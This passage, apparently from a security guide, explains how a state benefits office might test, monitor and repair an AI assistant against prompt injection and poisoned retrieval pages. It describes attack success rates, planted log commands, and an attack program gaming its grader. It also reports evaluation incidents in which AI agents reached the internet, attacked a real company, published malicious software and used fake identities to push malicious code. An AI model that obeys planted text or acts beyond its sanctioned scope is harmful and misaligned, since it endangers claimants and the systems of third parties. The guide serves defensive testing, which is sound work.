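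More often it understates the attacker's chances, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. But when they reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Once an attacker has found a text that works, the relevant $p$ is therefore nearer 50% than 0.5%, and sending three more emails gives roughly an 88% chance of another success.

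Skill also varies widely among attackers. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of the five, a single person had supplied every attack. An average over all participants therefore mostly reflects less skilled attackers.

The $3/n$ rule is also limited to attacks drawn from the same source as the test. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a tester who used Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker would have seen no successes in 100 tasks and put the success rate below about 3%. The calculation would be correct, but it would apply only to that attacker. The stronger attacker, with the same 150 tries per task, succeeded in 13% of tasks.

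The same caution applies to the output check that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule gives a limit of 0.02%, but a single system generated the attacks, building new ones from old ones, so they amount to far fewer than 15,000 independent tests. Being able to read the code and see what it blocks is a better reason to trust the check.

### A test plan for the benefits assistant

The office can set its pass thresholds by deciding how often it could tolerate each kind of harm. Suppose, as before, that 20 messages a day contain an injection, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. In the worst case, all 5,000 injections have the same goal. If the office can tolerate $h$ successes a year, the highest acceptable success rate is $h/5{,}000$. By the $3/n$ rule, testers would need about $15{,}000/h$ attempts without a success to support that rate.

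| Attacker's goal | Tolerable successes | Highest success rate | Clean attempts needed | Result of the adaptive test that blocks approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send another household's data outside the office | One in ten years | 0.002% | 150,000 | Any success |
| Hide an appeal, or misstate income in a summary | Five a year | 0.1% | 3,000 | Any success that testers can repeat and a caseworker does not notice |
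| Save a false note to the open case | 25 a year | 0.5% | 600 | A note without a label showing that an outsider's text influenced it |
| Waste computing time | 100 a year | 2% | 150 | Any message that exceeds the spending limit |

The tolerable numbers are invented, and another office might choose very different ones, but any sensible choice leads to the same difficulty in the first row. Nobody can write 150,000 meaningfully different attacks, so testers can never show that a disclosure is rare enough by attacking the model.

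Testers should test that row differently, by bypassing the model and sending the surrounding software the tool calls that a manipulated model might make: a look-up of a different case, an email to a different address, an attachment from another household, or a change to a claimant's contact details. The software must refuse every one. This is ordinary software testing, and it works because the list of tools and fields is short. If the office has fixed the case number and recipient in software, the result does not depend on how persuasive an email is.

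The 3,000 attempts for the second row can be automated variations on known attacks, spread over letters, emails, attachments and case notes. For the reasons above, they set only a minimum standard. In the adaptive stage, two outside specialists might work for three weeks with the design documents and access to the assistant's logs. They should also run an automated attacker built on the strongest model they can get, with at least 300 tries per goal.

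The test should include caseworkers because they are part of the defence. Some of them should process a normal day's messages on the test system, with a few attacks mixed in, without knowing which messages are hostile. An attack has succeeded if a caseworker approves a dangerous email.

The authorising official should approve the thresholds before testing starts. Otherwise the office will be tempted to set them loosely enough to accept whatever the testers found. If an attack succeeds and the office fixes the weakness, testers should write new attacks against the fix, because rerunning the old one shows only that the office has blocked that wording.

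### How tests mislead

A test can find no weaknesses because the attack tool is broken. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, reports an example. Its automated adaptive attack never scored above zero against most of the models and defences, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. The office can guard against this problem by having testers first run their tool against a copy of the assistant with its defences switched off. If the tool can't break that copy, its failure against the real configuration isn't evidence that the defences work.

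A vendor's test of the model without its tools can make a well-designed system look less secure than it is, because the score doesn't reflect protections such as a fixed recipient field or an output check. The test also misses weaknesses that arise only in the office's own software, such as a connector that pastes a claimant's letter into the caseworker's message.

Automated graders make mistakes as well. Testers often use a language model to judge whether an attack worked, and an attacking program rewarded by that model's scores may learn to get high scores without a successful attack. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker earned high scores just by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand, and in the competition human judges settled appeals against the automatic scoring.

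Missed attacks are more dangerous for an official than false alarms. If a grader recognises only a share $s$ of successful attacks, finding none in $n$ attempts limits the true success rate to about $3/(sn)$. A grader that misses one success in five therefore raises a 1% limit to 1.25%, and if it cannot recognise a new kind of attack at all, the limit is worthless. For the benefits assistant, software can check most outcomes directly by recording which records the assistant opened and which emails left the test system. A language model then needs to judge only the summaries, and a person should read a sample of them, including some that the model marked as safe.

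### Keeping the test contained

A successful test attack makes the assistant do something harmful, so the test system must have no way to do real harm. In 2026, several organisations with far more experience than a benefits office got this wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the environment. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was online.

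Anthropic found these three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, but the review missed some runs with internet access. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. In July it had mainly blamed the set-up, but it now concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the targets were real and pursued their task recklessly.

AISI's case was different because its testers had given the models internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the alarm came from general security monitoring, which flagged unusual traffic.

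These were hacking tests with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off, and an assistant that summarises letters is unlikely to behave as those models did. The automated attacker is more like them, because it is a capable agent instructed to break something. The assistant poses a simpler risk. If its test copy is connected to the real mail gateway and real case files, a successful attack will send a family's details to a real address.

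The test copy should therefore contain only invented claimants, which also keeps it clear of SEC530's rule on production data. Its mail server should record messages and deliver none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out further rules for outside testers, and most of them suit the office:

- Allow no outside connection except to the model's own service, and keep the access keys outside the test environment.
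- Verify this before every evaluation.
- Tell the attacking agent what it may not do ("do not access the internet"), instead of telling it what is supposedly impossible.
- Monitor its actions as they happen, and end any run that goes out of scope.

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published similar practices on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include single-use test infrastructure, a monitored gateway that permits only listed connections, and a risk assessment before testing starts. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count a prompt injection as an instruction. An assistant that obeys instructions planted in a letter would therefore fall outside the definition, while an attacking agent that left the test environment on its own could fall within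 it.

### Permission to attack

SI-3-COV's ban on experimenting with malicious programs probably does not cover planted text, but it could cover other parts of the test. An automated attack tool is a program built to defeat a security measure, so a strict assessor might object to it. An attachment containing real malware clearly falls under the ban.

VITA almost certainly did not mean to ban all such work, since SA-11(5) requires penetration testing. But a tester whose account triggers an alarm should not have to rely on that argument. Written permission is wise even for planted text and close to essential for attack software. For real malware, the agency may also need a security exception. The office can avoid that question by using a harmless test file, which is all SI-3(6) in SEC530 requires.

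The permission should come from the agency head or the information security officer. It should name the testers, the test system, the dates, the permitted kinds of attack and the person who can stop the test. The model's vendor should also agree in writing, because the hostile text will run on its servers and its monitoring may otherwise suspend the office's account during the test.

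## Monitoring, repair and renewed approval

A test covers one configuration for a few weeks, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the assistant runs. The assistant may also behave differently outside the test. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on agentic AI warns that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during evaluations, and it calls for continuous monitoring. Once the benefits assistant is in service, the office needs logs that let it detect an attack and reconstruct it afterwards.

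### What to record

SI-4 leaves the monitoring objectives to the agency and does not mention prompts or models, so the office has to write its own list. A useful record of one message would contain the following.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, caseworker and open case | Whose permissions the assistant was using |
| System prompt version and the caseworker's request | What the office and the caseworker asked for |
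| Every letter and retrieved passage, with its source, version and hash | Which text could have steered the model |
| Model version, settings and vendor safeguards | Whether the model had changed |
| Tool calls and results, including calls the software refused | What the assistant did or tried to do |
| Answers, refusals and warnings | What the caseworker saw |
| Approvals | Whether a person could have stopped the action |

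The software around the model should write this log, since a manipulated model could leave things out. The log should include the retrieved passages, which are easy to forget. A log of only questions and answers would show that the assistant quoted a wrong income limit, but not which page the limit came from.

Commercial products may not keep these records by default. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells customers to turn on logging of prompts, answers, filter results and plugin use. An authorising official should therefore ask to see a complete record of one real message rather than accept a statement that the product "supports logging".

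### What the federal logging memo requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) changed the federal logging rules in May 2026 with memorandum M-26-14, Vought's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). Agencies must be able to search logs for six months after creation and retrieve them for a year. The previous memo required 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

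M-26-14 covers every information system that an agency runs or that a third party runs on its behalf, except national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems. It would cover a federal benefits assistant, and probably the vendor's part of it. The memo discusses AI only as a tool for attackers and for analysing logs, and has no specific requirements for logging AI systems. But it does require logs that let an agency determine how an attacker got in and which data the attack affected. For a prompt injection, an agency can hardly do that without a record of the text the model read.

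CISA published more detailed guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture, on 20 August 2026. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) lists the architecture's items for AI systems: user prompts, system prompts, outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and model lineage. Barmettler's company sells help with these rules, but the list is close to what an investigator would want. It does not explicitly include retrieved passages, so an agency that copied it might not log them.

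Agencies had to submit logging plans by 18 November and must reach the first level of OMB's maturity model by 18 December. The third level, due in July 2027, requires only three months of searchable logs, but Barmettler points out that the six-month minimum still applies.

None of this binds a Virginia agency, but CISA encourages state governments to measure their logging against the guidance, as Edwards (2026) notes in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. The benefits office could adopt the federal periods in its security plan.

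### Privacy and storage cost

An assistant that handles text needs little storage. A normal message has 24,000 tokens, which take up 96 kilobytes at about four bytes each. The office's 2,000 daily messages would fill 192 megabytes, or 48 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days, which fits on a memory stick. Scanned attachments are larger, but the office already keeps those in its case files.

Keeping logs searchable costs more than just storing them. According to CISA's guidance, as quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026), keeping everything in expensive storage for daily use is often unnecessary and unsustainable. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes the alternative of deciding which data staff must be able to search immediately, which can move to cheaper storage, and which needs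 an unalterable copy as evidence.

The stronger objection is privacy, because a full log copies every claimant's letter, including medical details, into a second store that security staff can read. The office could instead log a link to each letter and case note, along with a hash. But if a caseworker later edits the note, the hash will show that it changed but can't be used to recover the words the model saw.

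A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a year. For the first six months, security staff can search it for a stated reason. After that, two people must agree to open it. At the end of the year, the office deletes the text but keeps the page identifiers and hashes for as long as a claimant can challenge the decision, so that it can still find the cases a false page affected. Someone responsible for public records should approve the deletion date. The US National Archives' guidance for federal agencies offers no single rule on which AI material to preserve, as Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*.

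### Which signals reveal an attack

The most useful alarms come from events that should almost never happen in normal work.

| Signal | What it may reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that the software refuses | An injection trying to reach another case | An injection that uses only permitted calls |
| An email to a fictitious claimant | A leak of many records | A leak of one real household's file |
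| Far more steps or tokens than usual | An attempt to exhaust the budget | A short instruction |
| A page whose hash is not on the approved list | Tampering with the retrieval store | A false page that staff approved |
| Several odd messages from one sender | Someone refining an attack | An attack that works first time |
| A warning from a classifier | Familiar attack wording | New wording |

Measured detection rates exist mainly for the last row. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared classifiers on two benchmarks for agents. Four of them (Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and two versions of Prompt Guard 2) raised almost no false alarms and caught more than half of the injections on each benchmark. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught more than 70%. If 20 injections reach the office each day, a 70% detection rate lets six through to the model. More would probably get through in practice,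 because every attack in the tests came from a fixed template and none was adaptive.

False alarms depend on the format of the text as well as its content, so a classifier that raises few on ordinary prose may raise more on web pages or database results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool results and counting the tasks they would block.

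A small trial can also underestimate the false-alarm rate. *PVDetector* (2026) proposes a detector for single-purpose agents and sets the threshold so that at most one of 100 harmless queries triggers an alarm. If the true rate were 1%, the benefits office would get 20 false alarms a day. But one false alarm in 100 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, or 94 a day. The office should calibrate the threshold on several thousand of its own messages before promising that staff will read every alert.

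A model's warning about an attack does not show that the model resisted it. *LogJack* (2026) tested AI agents that diagnose faults by reading system logs, with commands planted in those logs. Some models flagged the attack and still ran a command. A model can also rely too heavily on the logs. In all five trials, Devstral 2 123B ran a planted command that changed access permissions, giving as its reason that the logs documented it as the solution. The investigator should always check the tool calls, whatever the model wrote about them. If the office uses a language model to read the assistant's logs, that model should have no tools, because the logs are full of outsiders' text.

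Distorted summaries produce none of these signals. The office could have each of its 40 caseworkers compare one randomly chosen summary a day with the original letter. This would catch a frequent problem, but a single hidden appeal among 2,000 messages would have only a 2% chance of being sampled. Caseworkers need to read the original letters where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Repair without a patch

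The SI-2 deadline for installing updates is 90 days in version 9.1 and normally 30 days in SEC530. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions comes from its training, and the vendor may have no update that removes it. Even when the vendor releases a better model, the deadline is too long for an attack already in use. If an attack text that has worked once works again half the time, an attacker who sends it daily can expect 15 more successes in 30 days and 45 in 90.

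The office's four practical repairs are to remove a tool, tighten a rule in the surrounding software, change the model or switch the assistant off. Removing a tool is usually the best first step, because an administrator can do it in minutes and the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Changing the model is slower and less certain, since the new one needs testing and may have other weaknesses. The security plan could set deadlines like these, counted from the first credible report.

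| Deadline | Repair | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Switch off the tool the attack used, or the whole assistant if it is harming claimants | The software refuses a direct call to that tool |
| 4 hours | Withdraw suspect pages; return to the last approved model if the fault followed a model change | Searches no longer return the pages; the log shows the earlier model |
| 10 business days | Tighten permissions, checks or approvals | New attacks written against the fix fail |
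| 30 days | Change the model, or redesign the task so that it no longer needs the tool | The new configuration passes the full test |

If no repair passes its test by day 30, the tool stays off. Leaving it on while the vendor investigates would mean accepting a new risk, which only the authorising official can do.

Switching the assistant off is realistic only if the office can work without it. Each of the office's 40 caseworkers would have to handle 50 messages a day, so managers should decide in advance which letters come first. Otherwise they will be under pressure to turn the assistant back on before anyone knows what went wrong.

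### What the federal patching directive covers

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, telling federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer low-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four factors that determine each deadline: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, although some minor flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies must start meeting them by 7 December 2026.

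The directive applies to federal information systems, including those that other organisations run for an agency, and makes no exception for AI, so it covers a federal assistant's servers, search program and connectors. It fits the model itself poorly, because CISA's catalogue identifies flaws by CVE number and a general susceptibility to planted instructions has none. A specific attack on a product can have one, as EchoLeak did, but customers may still have no patch to install.

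The directive does not cover Virginia agencies, but it may affect them through their suppliers. FedRAMP (2026) made matching rules mandatory for its certified cloud services from 7 December 2026. A provider that is not ready may keep its certificate under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Providers may also reduce a vulnerability's risk instead of fully fixing it, if attackers can then no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw over the internet. That is closer to how an office repairs a language model. However, the benefits assistant has to read mail from the internet, so the office can reduce the damage from an attack more easily than it can reduce the assistant's exposure.

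Two practices from the directive and its accompanying guidance would be worth copying. In certain cases, the directive requires agencies to check whether anyone exploited a flaw before it was fixed. Under the guidance, they also collect the required evidence before applying critical patches. For the assistant, this means searching old logs for the same attack and saving the exact configuration before changing the model, because nobody can reproduce the fault once the vendor has withdrawn that version.

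### When the supplier changes the model

A vendor may offer a model under both a dated version name and a name that always refers to the latest version. The office should use the dated name, a practice called version pinning, and have its software reject any answer labeled with a different version.

Pinning a model version may not prevent the vendor from changing its filters or adding hidden instructions under the same version name. The wide gap between Opus 4.8's results with and without safeguards suggests that such changes can matter as much as a new model. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of changes to the safeguards as well as the weights.

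The office can also look for unannounced changes by running the same test every day. Suppose the approved model obeys a harmless planted instruction in 2% of runs. The office makes 100 runs a day and raises an alarm if the model obeys in seven or more. With $p$ as the chance that it obeys in one run, and the runs independent, the chance of an alarm is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{100} \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k}.$$

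At $p = 2\%$, the daily chance of a false alarm is 0.4%, or about one false alarm in a working year. If a silent change raises $p$ to 10%, the test has an 88% chance of detecting it on the first day. The test would not detect a change that affects only other kinds of attack, so the daily set should include several kinds.

The office can pin a model version only until the vendor retires it. Approving a replacement takes seven weeks, with three for adaptive testing, three for fixes and new attacks, and one for the official's decision. A contract that requires 90 days' notice of retirement would leave almost six weeks to spare. If the vendor has to withdraw a version immediately for security reasons, the office can run the replacement without its email tool until testing is complete.

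CA-6 requires the official to renew approval early if the environment changes, but it does not define which changes count. The office could use these rules to decide.

| Change | Test | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed policy page | Held-out questions | No |
| Patch to the office's own servers | Normal software tests | No |
| Wording of the system prompt | Held-out questions and known attacks | No, unless results get worse |
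| Vendor's filters or safeguards | Known attacks and a short adaptive test | If results get worse |
| New model version, including a "minor" one | Full test | Yes |
| New tool, wider permissions or a new source of outside text | Full test, including direct tool calls | Yes |
| Return to a previously approved model | Held-out questions and attacks found since its approval | Official confirms |
| Opening the assistant to the public | New list of attacks and full test | Yes, with a new package |

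Small changes can add up, so the office should also run the full test before each annual renewal.

### A poisoned page, from first alert to restored service

VITA lists an incident form and a playbook among its AI resources. The playbook, the *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, sets deadlines from one hour to 20 business days after an incident. Suppose someone lowers the income limit for a family of four on a guidance page of a partner organisation's website, and the benefits office copies the altered page. A member of the policy staff approves it without checking the figure. Nine working days later, at ten on a Tuesday morning, a caseworker notices that the limit the assistant gives looks too low.

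No automatic alarm has gone off because the page's hash matches the approved copy, the assistant has made only normal tool calls, and none of the held-out questions covers this limit.

**Within one hour.** The caseworker saves the answer and tells the AI system owner, whom the playbook puts in charge of the response. The owner turns off policy questions but leaves the summaries running, and orders staff not to delete anything. The owner must then choose a severity level. Level 1 includes significantly inaccurate *automated* decisions about benefits, while Level 2 includes inaccurate information that staff caught before it affected a decision. This case fits neither, because caseworkers made the decisions after reading a false answer. The owner sensibly chooses Level 1 and immediately notifies management, the data governance officer, the information security officer and legal counsel.

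The playbook's severity levels are based on how many people's details reached an *unauthorised* AI system, with one to nine people at Level 3. They do not directly cover an approved assistant that emails a file to a stranger. By numbers alone, a leak of one family's new address to a violent former partner would be a medium incident. The office should decide how to rate such leaks before it needs the playbook.

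**Within four hours**, the response team opens the log of the caseworker's question, finds the lower limit in one of the five retrieved passages, and tests whether that passage caused the error. The team runs the question 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it, on the same model version. The wrong limit appears in 19 of the runs with the passage and in none of the runs without it.

The playbook requires removing affected data from the retrieval system but forbids deleting evidence, so the team first copies the page, its hash and its approval record to storage that nobody can alter. It then removes the page from the store and the search index, and stops copying from the partner's site. Searching by hash would find only identical copies, so the team also searches for similar wording. It finds the false limit in a case note where a caseworker had pasted the assistant's answer, and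 corrects the note.

Two other measures in the playbook would not help. Adding a line to the system prompt would leave the false page in place, and the log records no model change to reverse.

The team next searches for every answer that used the page and finds 130, connected with 34 decisions, six of which were refusals. Retrieval doesn't prove that the page affected a decision, so caseworkers recheck all 34 against the law, starting with the refusals, and find that four were wrong.

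The office reports a security issue to VITA's Fusion Center within 24 hours. The playbook also requires it to tell people within 48 hours if inaccurate AI-generated personal information affected decisions about them. A finding that a family earns too much concerns that family, though counsel might argue that an income limit is not personal information. The office writes to the four households by the 48-hour deadline, explains what happened and tells them how to have their records corrected.

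**Within five business days**, the office and the Fusion Center investigate, and the partner confirms that an intruder changed its page. Under the playbook, investigators consider whether the error was a hallucination, bias in the training data or a failure of human review. Human review did partly fail here, but the office should add deliberate attack to the list, or an investigator might blame the staff member and look no further. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks that the office could consult when making such additions.

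Within ten business days, the office reverses the four refusals, moves all income limits into a small table that two people maintain, and requires a second reviewer to compare every outside page with the law. Testers then try to get a different false page past the new process and fail.

The playbook has no step for switching a system back on, so the office sets its own conditions: searches must no longer return the false page, the assistant must pass the held-out questions, which now include every income limit, and the authorising official must confirm in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assistant resumes answering policy questions on the ninth business day.

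VITA's *Information Security Incident Response Procedure* also calls for a review within 20 business days, once service is back to normal. The main problem is that the false limit went unnoticed for nine working days. In the review, the office decides to have software compare the limits in the assistant's answers with the new table every night. This check would have caught the page on its first day in use.

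## What AI-specific standards add

Much of the benefits office's security depends on rules it had to write itself, such as the thresholds in its test plan and the checks on outgoing email. These rules will carry more weight with an authorising official if the office can trace them to published requirements, and several AI standards contain such requirements. The most useful are testable, meaning that two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict, as with "the assistant refuses to open any case except the current one" rather than "the assistant is secure". Virginia's AI rules contain a few testable requirements, mostly about limiting and recording what a system does. NIST's overlays for language models and agents would probably help more, but NIST has not written them yet.

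### EA-225, Virginia's AI standard

VITA's *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* (November 2023) sets the state's technical requirements for AI. VITA still listed it as its AI standard in November 2026, and an update for AI agents planned for that year does not seem to have appeared. The requirements are mandatory for agencies and suppliers. An agency that wants to depart from one needs an approved exception before it buys or builds anything.

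Five of the requirements bear directly on attacks.

| Requirement | A test an assessor could run | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-603: staff can deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly | Have an administrator switch off the email tool, and time it | No deadline |
| AI-608: records show where data came from and how it changed | Pick 20 policy pages and trace each to its source and approver | May not reach the vendor's training data |
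| AI-702: logs of decision paths allow "traceability and replay" | Pick five old messages and rebuild everything the model read | A second run may give a different answer |
| AI-716: measures protect models from tampering and theft | Alter a file on a test copy and see whether anyone is alerted | No method or interval |
| AI-601: yearly certification of trustworthiness | Check that a dated certificate exists | No certifier, method or pass mark |

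The certification is the weakest of the five, though it sounds like the strongest. VITA took its criteria from the characteristics of a trustworthy system listed in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. One of these, "secure and resilient", requires a system to withstand unexpected adverse events and degrade safely. An assistant that copes well with a server failure could meet that description and still obey instructions planted in a letter. AI-602 requires testing throughout a system's life, but its stated aim is accurate answers, which concerns reliability rather than robustness. The office could make the certificate more useful by timing it with the yearly renewal of its authorisation and attaching the results of the full adaptive test.

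AI-710 requires a system's data to be at least 90% accurate. In a store of 40,000 policy pages, 4,000 could be wrong and the office would still comply. In the earlier example, one poisoned page led to four wrong decisions.

EA-225 also sets recovery targets of four hours for business-critical systems and 24 hours for non-critical ones, which could work against security. After the poisoned page, the office kept policy questions switched off until the ninth business day. The office should ask VITA in advance whether a deliberate shutdown counts as an outage, so that it doesn't have to apply for an exception during an attack.

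Two other requirements could stop the benefits assistant altogether. AI-708 allows agencies to use non-public data only with approved AI services running in Commonwealth cloud environments, but the assistant's vendor runs the model on its own servers. AI-709 forbids AI systems to use "data sets that include confidential data", and claimants' files contain a lot of it. VITA may have meant only training data, but the sentence breaks off before the end and doesn't settle the matter. VITA's newer AI policy does allow confidential data in some private systems, but EA-225 remains mandatory as written. The office should get a ruling or an exception before it signs a contract.

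### EA400, the policy on using AI

That newer policy is EA400, VITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026). VITA revised it on 30 June 2026, but the preface still has a placeholder for the effective date.

The policy's most useful requirement for the assistant is that AI systems "must not have unrestricted access to large volumes of personal data". This gives the office a binding reason to limit each session to one case, and an assessor can test the limit by sending the look-up tool a different case number. The policy also allows sensitive and confidential data only in private AI systems open exclusively to Commonwealth users. A rented model might qualify if the vendor sets up a separate service for the state, but the office should ask VITA about this too.

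EA400 requires extra protection for systems that process data about people receiving public benefits, so it covers the assistant explicitly. The protection must include security measures "beyond standard safeguards" and more human oversight. VITA does not define those measures, so an assessor would struggle to fail an office for choosing weak ones. An office that wants to pay for output checks or outside testers can still cite this requirement in its budget request.

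An agency must review the results of any red-teaming (tests in which people attack the system as an adversary would) that its vendor has done, and work with the vendor to fix the problems before launch. An assessor can check that someone reviewed a report, but there is no report to review if the vendor did no red-teaming. EA400 treats a failure to provide security information as a sign of risk, not as grounds for refusal.

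Agencies must also track security metrics, which include their own red-teaming, the frequency of anomalies, incident response times and "time-to-bypass". VITA sets no thresholds and does not define time-to-bypass, but the name suggests the time an attacker needs to get past the defences. That time depends heavily on the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the attacker makes $r$ attempts an hour, the expected time is

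$$T = \frac{1}{rp}.$$

If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a person making ten attempts an hour would need 20 hours on average to succeed, while a program making 600 an hour would need 20 minutes against the same system. The office should therefore report the time together with the number of attempts, the attacking model and the testers' knowledge of the defences. If nobody succeeds in 60 hours of testing, it should record "more than 60 hours, with this attacker".

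Agencies must also monitor for anomalies, and VITA suggests using control limits, confidence intervals and integrity constraints. The daily run of 100 planted instructions, with an alarm at seven successes, uses a control limit. A rule that every email must go to the claimant in the open case is an integrity constraint, which is much easier to test than the control limit.

EA400 requires annual audits of high-risk AI systems but does not define "high-risk". Auditors must check data minimisation, consent, access records and requests from the people concerned. An assistant could pass that audit without being tested against attacks.

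The policy also bans "black box" AI, meaning systems whose decision logic nobody can explain, from "any decision-making or approval process". On a strict reading, this would rule out every current language model for the office's work, because the assistant indicates to caseworkers whether a household seems to qualify. A looser reading would allow the assistant as long as caseworkers decide claims from the law and the original documents. The looser reading is more plausible, since EA400 elsewhere provides a disclaimer for decisions made with AI assistance. The security plan should still state which reading the office relies on. A model's own account of its reasons would not be enough to explain its decision logic, because a manipulated model can produce a false account.

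Neither EA-225 nor EA400 mentions prompt injection or data poisoning. EA400 does mention extraction attacks, and it requires agencies to watermark AI-generated material to deter them. A watermark might help show later that someone had copied the model's output, but it would not stop a planted instruction from making the model send out a case file. EA400's required inventory is more useful. It must list every third-party component, including foundation models and data, which partly makes up for the supply-chain controls that VITA left out of SEC530.

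Agencies don't yet have a ready-made secure design to follow either. In July 2026, VITA's *Enterprise Architecture* page listed a design pattern for retrieval-augmented generation only as coming "Soon".

### How a NIST overlay works

An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, filling in some of the values they leave blank and explaining how to apply them to that system. The most detailed example for AI so far is an annotated outline from NIST (2026), dated January, for organisations that use predictive AI. It covers predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' résumés.

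To build the overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls that could reduce them, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and then tailors the selection to the two situations.

RA-5, for example, requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities but leaves the frequency blank. In the outline's entry for this control, NIST fills the blank with scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's own risk assessment. The entry also states that RA-5 applies throughout the system's life and gives identifiers for the relevant attacks. An assessor could easily check for a scan at deployment and after each significant change, but the organisation still chooses the regular interval.

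RA-5 is the only one of the outline's eleven worked examples with a value filled in. The other ten add guidance, and none changes the wording of a control. Some of the guidance would suit the benefits assistant anyway:

- AC-6, on least privilege, covers AI agents and other software as well as people. Organisations should consider giving each service its own identity, which would let the office log the assistant's actions separately from the caseworker's.
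- CM-4 concerns the effects of a change. NIST warns that a minor change of configuration can significantly alter a model's behaviour, which supports the office's rule of retesting after changes that look small.
- SA-15(1) is about quality metrics. NIST expects an organisation not to deploy a model that misses the metrics it has set, and suggests including resistance to known types of attack. The office could put its pass thresholds under this control, with adaptive attacks added.

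The guidance on SI-3(8), which covers unauthorised commands, would be a poor model for the later overlays because it recommends checking input for system-level commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may be reasonable for a program that scores sensor readings, but David C warned against making the comparison with SQL injection for language models.

The outline also lists controls that NIST may add. VITA marks nine of them as not applicable in SEC530, including output filtering (SI-15), restricting input to trusted sources (SI-10(5)) and provenance (SR-4). If NIST keeps these nine, a Virginia agency will have a good published reason to adopt them voluntarily.

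However, a Virginia agency can't simply add an overlay to SEC530. NIST assumes the agency has already implemented the federal baseline for moderate-impact systems. That baseline includes supply-chain controls, and SEC530 has none. The agency would first need to compare the baseline with its own security plan, or it might rely on protections it doesn't have.

### The overlays that do not exist yet

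The benefits assistant needs the overlays for generative AI and for agents, which NIST plans to publish as NISTIR 8605B and 8605D. The series also includes a general introduction, the predictive-AI volume and one for developers. NIST intended to issue drafts of the introduction and the predictive-AI volume by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

That schedule has slipped. In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still described all five use cases as proposed and had nothing newer than the January outline. Even the finished overlays will be advisory, since NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

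The office can write its own entries in the meantime. In NIST's format, one for output filtering might look like this:

| Field | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SI-15, Information Output Filtering |
| In the moderate baseline | No |
| Life-cycle phase | Model deployment |
| Assumption | The look-up tool returns only the open case |
| Value filled in | Every email and tool call that the assistant produces |
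| Guidance | Software compares the recipient and attachments with the open case and refuses any mismatch |
| Attack | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection |
| Evidence (added by the office) | The software refuses every wrong recipient and attachment that testers send it directly |

NIST's format has no field for evidence, so the office added the last row. Without it, an assessor would know what the office intended but not how to tell whether the filter works.

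### Two meanings of "SI"

The overlay project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026. NIST renamed it to comply with the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaces "AI" with "SI" in federal documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents.

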